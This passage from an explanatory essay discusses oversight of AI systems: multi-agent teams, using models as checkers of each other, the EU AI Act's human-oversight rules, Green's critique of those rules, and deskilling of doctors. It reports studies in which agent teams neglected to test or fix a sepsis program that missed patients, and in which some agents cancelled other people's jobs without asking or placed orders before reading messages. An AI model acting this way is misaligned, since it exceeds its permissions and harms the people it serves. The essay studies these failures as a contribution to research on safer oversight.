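Companies also combine AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) into teams, where the agents could check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that all ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per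 patient, but no program could do both.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, programs built by teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the other two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

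Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to somebody else. Each agent had its own part of the program to write. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Sagan had described the same problem among human checkers.

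Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was for the team's manager, also an AI, to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

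The two goals conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different trade-off with cost rather than a programming error. The study used only Anthropic's models, and a team with models from several companies might review its work better. But peer review produced poor results, so more reviewers don't necessarily mean more safety.

Agents can also interfere with each other when each one serves a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, created 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. They ran each scenario once with a separate agent for each person, where the agents could message each other, and once with a single coordinator serving everyone. The table shows the results for two Anthropic models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

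| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to add code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, group bookings and food orders, the coordinator met a person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

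The groups failed in different ways. When they shared a computing budget, many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Agents from some other companies often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In the group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading the others' messages.

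Simple rules fixed some of these problems. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts, blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% for rerunning them without the block.

A coordinator did better on average in these scenarios, but one bad decision by it can affect everyone it serves. The study didn't measure how often that happens.

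Identical agents can also fail because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources. Giving each agent in a group a different random number helped more groups complete all their jobs, even though the agents' overall preference for one resource barely changed. Some computers similarly wait a random time before reconnecting to a busy server, so that they don't all reconnect at once.

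### Using several models instead of a person

A second model can replace a human checker if it is different enough from the first. In the example of 10,000 cases, a machine that errs in 5% of them and a person who errs in 10% are both wrong in 246 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. If the checker is instead a second machine that also errs in 5%, and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong in 310. The second machine is then a worse checker than the person, even though it makes half as many mistakes. It would be better only if the correlation were below about 0.47.

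The available evidence favours choosing models from different companies and testing them on the same cases. Giving them different information should also help, just as radar was a useful check on the early-warning satellites because it supplied different information. The AI traders that herded less than professionals each had a private clue, whereas several models reading the same X-ray all use the same information. A person or an agent also needs the authority to act on what the checks find.

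Models are cheap enough to run on every case, so people could focus on the cases where the models disagree. Some older systems already treated disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway software that turned signals red when two separately written programs gave different results. This works well on a railway, where stopping the trains is usually safe.

The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody looks at the errors the machines share. If the questions are yes-or-no, the two machines in the example disagree in 380 cases and agree in the other 9,620, including the 310 that both get wrong. People would also need to check some of the agreed cases, without seeing the machines' answers first. A random sample of 300 agreed cases would contain about ten shared errors.

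## Legal duties of human oversight, accountability and lost skill

The law may require a person to oversee automated decisions even if two well-chosen models check each other's work better than a person could. Many countries have such laws, and the best reasons for them concern societal safety. Someone should be able to hear an objection, answer for a mistake and stop a system that works badly. But a company can comply by appointing an overseer who can't do any of these things.

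### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
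- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make human oversight possible by building controls into the system, specifying measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or both. The deployer must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

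A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people tend to accept the same false matches. The rule has a large exception for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate.

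None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, have until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* shows that the delay covers all high-risk obligations, so deployers also have more time.

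AI components of certain large EU databases have even longer, until the end of 2030, if they are in use before August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement came partly because companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to turn the law into working procedures.

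### The case for requiring a person

The strongest case for these duties is that a person can consider information the program doesn't have, which matters even if people are no more accurate than machines overall. Suppose a program refuses someone a benefit because their income looks too high, when most of it was a one-off payment that the form had no box for. An official with the authority to change the decision can listen to the person's explanation and correct the mistake.

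A responsible official also gives the claimant someone to hold to account. Courts can question officials and employers can discipline them, but neither can do much to a program.

Objections can also help society as a whole, because if a program applies the same wrong rule to everyone, one successful appeal may uncover thousands of mistakes. An agency can then stop using the program if it still employs people who know how to make the decisions. Oversight may also catch misuse, which IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* describes as part of the reasoning in the OECD's 2019 AI principles.

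A right to appeal corrects far fewer mistakes if nobody looks for patterns in them. Suppose a program gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If a fifth of those 500 people appeal and the reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes in their cases, 80 people get the right decision, leaving 420 with the wrong one. Those who don't appeal may well be the people with the least time, money or knowledge of the law.

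### Ben Green's objection

In the best-known critique of these laws, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, official guidance documents and other policies. He argues that most of them rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways they usually can't.

| What the policy emphasises | Number of policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
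| No important decision made solely by a machine | 20 | A token human signature may be enough to comply |
| A person free to use discretion | 14 | People often overrule algorithms when they shouldn't |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

Much of his evidence resembles the experiments on doctors and AI, but some comes from governments. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

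Counting how often people overrule a machine is a poor test of oversight. Some European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a program gets 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer reverses 1,000 of them at random. The reviewer would correct about 50 mistakes and create about 950 new ones, raising the total from 500 to about 1,400, but the 10% override rate might still satisfy an inspector.

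Green also objects that a human overseer makes a bad system easier to defend. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider a program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the estimate. But there is no reason to use an estimate that can't change any sentences.

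In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, even an officer who accepted every true match and rejected 90% of the false ones would still accept about ten false matches for every four true ones. Green reasonably holds the people who bought the system more responsible than those who used it. He wants governments to ban police use of facial recognition.

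### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than full automation. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. It would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthy algorithms could mostly run routine decisions. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people alone would make it.

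In intermediate cases, the agency could combine the two only if experiments showed that this improved decisions. It would test the arrangement with ordinary volunteers, then with the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

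Green concedes that better design can improve oversight, for example by asking people for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. He also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In some of the clinical data, specialists who were better than the AI were good at judging when to overrule it. These results suggest that oversight does not always fail, and they support Green's demand to test it in each setting.

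A stronger reply is that a council can't hear every claimant's case. It may approve a program that works well overall but makes a terrible mistake about one person, and that person needs an official who can reverse the decision. Public approval also doesn't guarantee fairness, because a majority may support a system that mostly harms a minority. Green's proposal therefore works best as an addition to individual appeals.

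Article 14 requires only part of what Green wants. People must be able to oversee a system "effectively", but the article doesn't set the share of errors they must catch or require a trial with real overseers. The delayed technical standards could fill this gap. A useful standard would have the provider show how many errors trained overseers catch at a realistic pace, and how many correct answers they overturn.

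### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The operator then protects the machine's reputation and, indirectly, the people who designed and managed it.

One of her cases is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite recurring trouble with a clogged pipe.

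Elish finds a similar pattern in the coverage of Air France 447. American reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the speed probes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. She also criticises regulators for certifying an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if people are bad at taking over in that time. Under this standard, a failed handover officially counts as a malfunction by the pilot alone.

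Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. By the time news reports blamed the computer, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to be more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and they could see that something was wrong.

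She examines a handful of accidents, too few to show how common the problem is, and she is concerned with public blame rather than legal liability. Operators can also deserve some of the blame, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash did, but that doesn't excuse Uber.

An overseer reduces harm if more people would be hurt without them. If removing them would change only who gets sued, they are just absorbing liability. Job titles don't show which is the case, but an employer could find out by slipping 100 known errors into the overseer's normal work over several months. An overseer who catches 60 is a real safeguard, while one who catches five probably isn't. The employer should find out why so many errors were missed before blaming that overseer for the next mistake.

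Workload will often be the reason a reviewer misses errors. A reviewer who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The manager who set that pace has in effect decided how much checking will happen, and should answer for the errors that get through.

### Whether AI makes doctors worse without it

Even an overseer with enough time and authority needs the skill to notice a mistake. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI to spot growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations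 done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

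The study's main weakness is that the patients may have changed in other ways between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose by 74% between the periods. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so it is unclear whether the examinations had become more hurried.

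The results with AI switched on strengthen this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although pooled trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors got worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A change in patients would also explain part of the fall in detection without AI.

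Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. If the effect is real, they may instead have been paying less attention on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

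| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small changes between the first and last periods could be due to chance. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. It also tested something different, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Both results would be correct if AI makes doctors less attentive while it is available and the effect fades once they stop using it.

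*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Pedersen et al., 2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a single centre with AI in half of its examination units, though doctors may have improved with experience over that period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes findings like the Polish one as a "signal" that needs further study. That seems right, and Budzyń and colleagues also call for randomised trials.

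None of these studies tested doctors who had learned with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. If careers last 30 years and every new doctor trains with AI, then after 15 years about half of all doctors will never have worked without it. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the first generation of plant operators.

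The damage from lost skill also grows with adoption. Suppose the Polish fall in adenoma detection is real and the AI fails during a period with 10,000 colonoscopies. If a tenth of the doctors normally use AI, they will miss adenomas they would once have found in about 60 patients. If all of them use it, the number rises to about 600, and there are no unaffected colleagues to take over or retrain them.

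### What a human fallback costs

A hospital may plan for staff to work without AI if it fails, but it may not have enough of them. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a hospital reduced its reading staff by the same share, those left could do only 56% of the work without AI. After ten working days they would be 4.4 days behind, and they would have no spare time to catch up when the AI came back. The hospital could avoid this by keeping the extra radiologists and giving them work that can wait, but it would then save much less money.

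Staff also need to practise working without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that moving effort to other tasks is harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI fails or misleads them.

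Practising without AI on real patients can harm them. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points and a clinic switches it off for a tenth of its 10,000 examinations, doctors will miss adenomas in about 80 more patients. The number may be lower, because if using AI makes doctors less careful without it, the trials have exaggerated its benefit. Simulators avoid this harm, and airlines already use them to maintain skills that pilots rarely need. But they require money and staff time, and a doctor who expects a test may be more alert than usual.

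Audits are hard because they need many examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 825 examinations without AI in each period. If it switched the AI off for a tenth of its patients, it would need over 8,000 examinations in total per period. Such audits can monitor a large clinic or a region, but they can't show whether one doctor has got worse.

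Some services don't need a full fallback because they can wait for a repair. Cancer screening, for example, can usually wait two weeks. Where even a two-minute delay is dangerous, as in an emergency dispatch centre, a second system that fails for different reasons may be cheaper than keeping enough people practised at doing the work themselves, although someone must still be able to repair both systems.

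Article 14 requires that a person can stop the system safely, but not that anyone can do the work afterwards. Spare staff cost a hospital money every year, and a hospital without them looks more efficient until the AI fails. Hospitals, like banks, therefore have only a weak incentive to pay for protection against a shared failure. In the kind of report Green proposes, regulators could ask for proof that staff can do the work, including the result of a planned day without the system. For routine screening, hospitals could choose a quiet day and have extra staff on call, conditions that are unlikely in a real outage.
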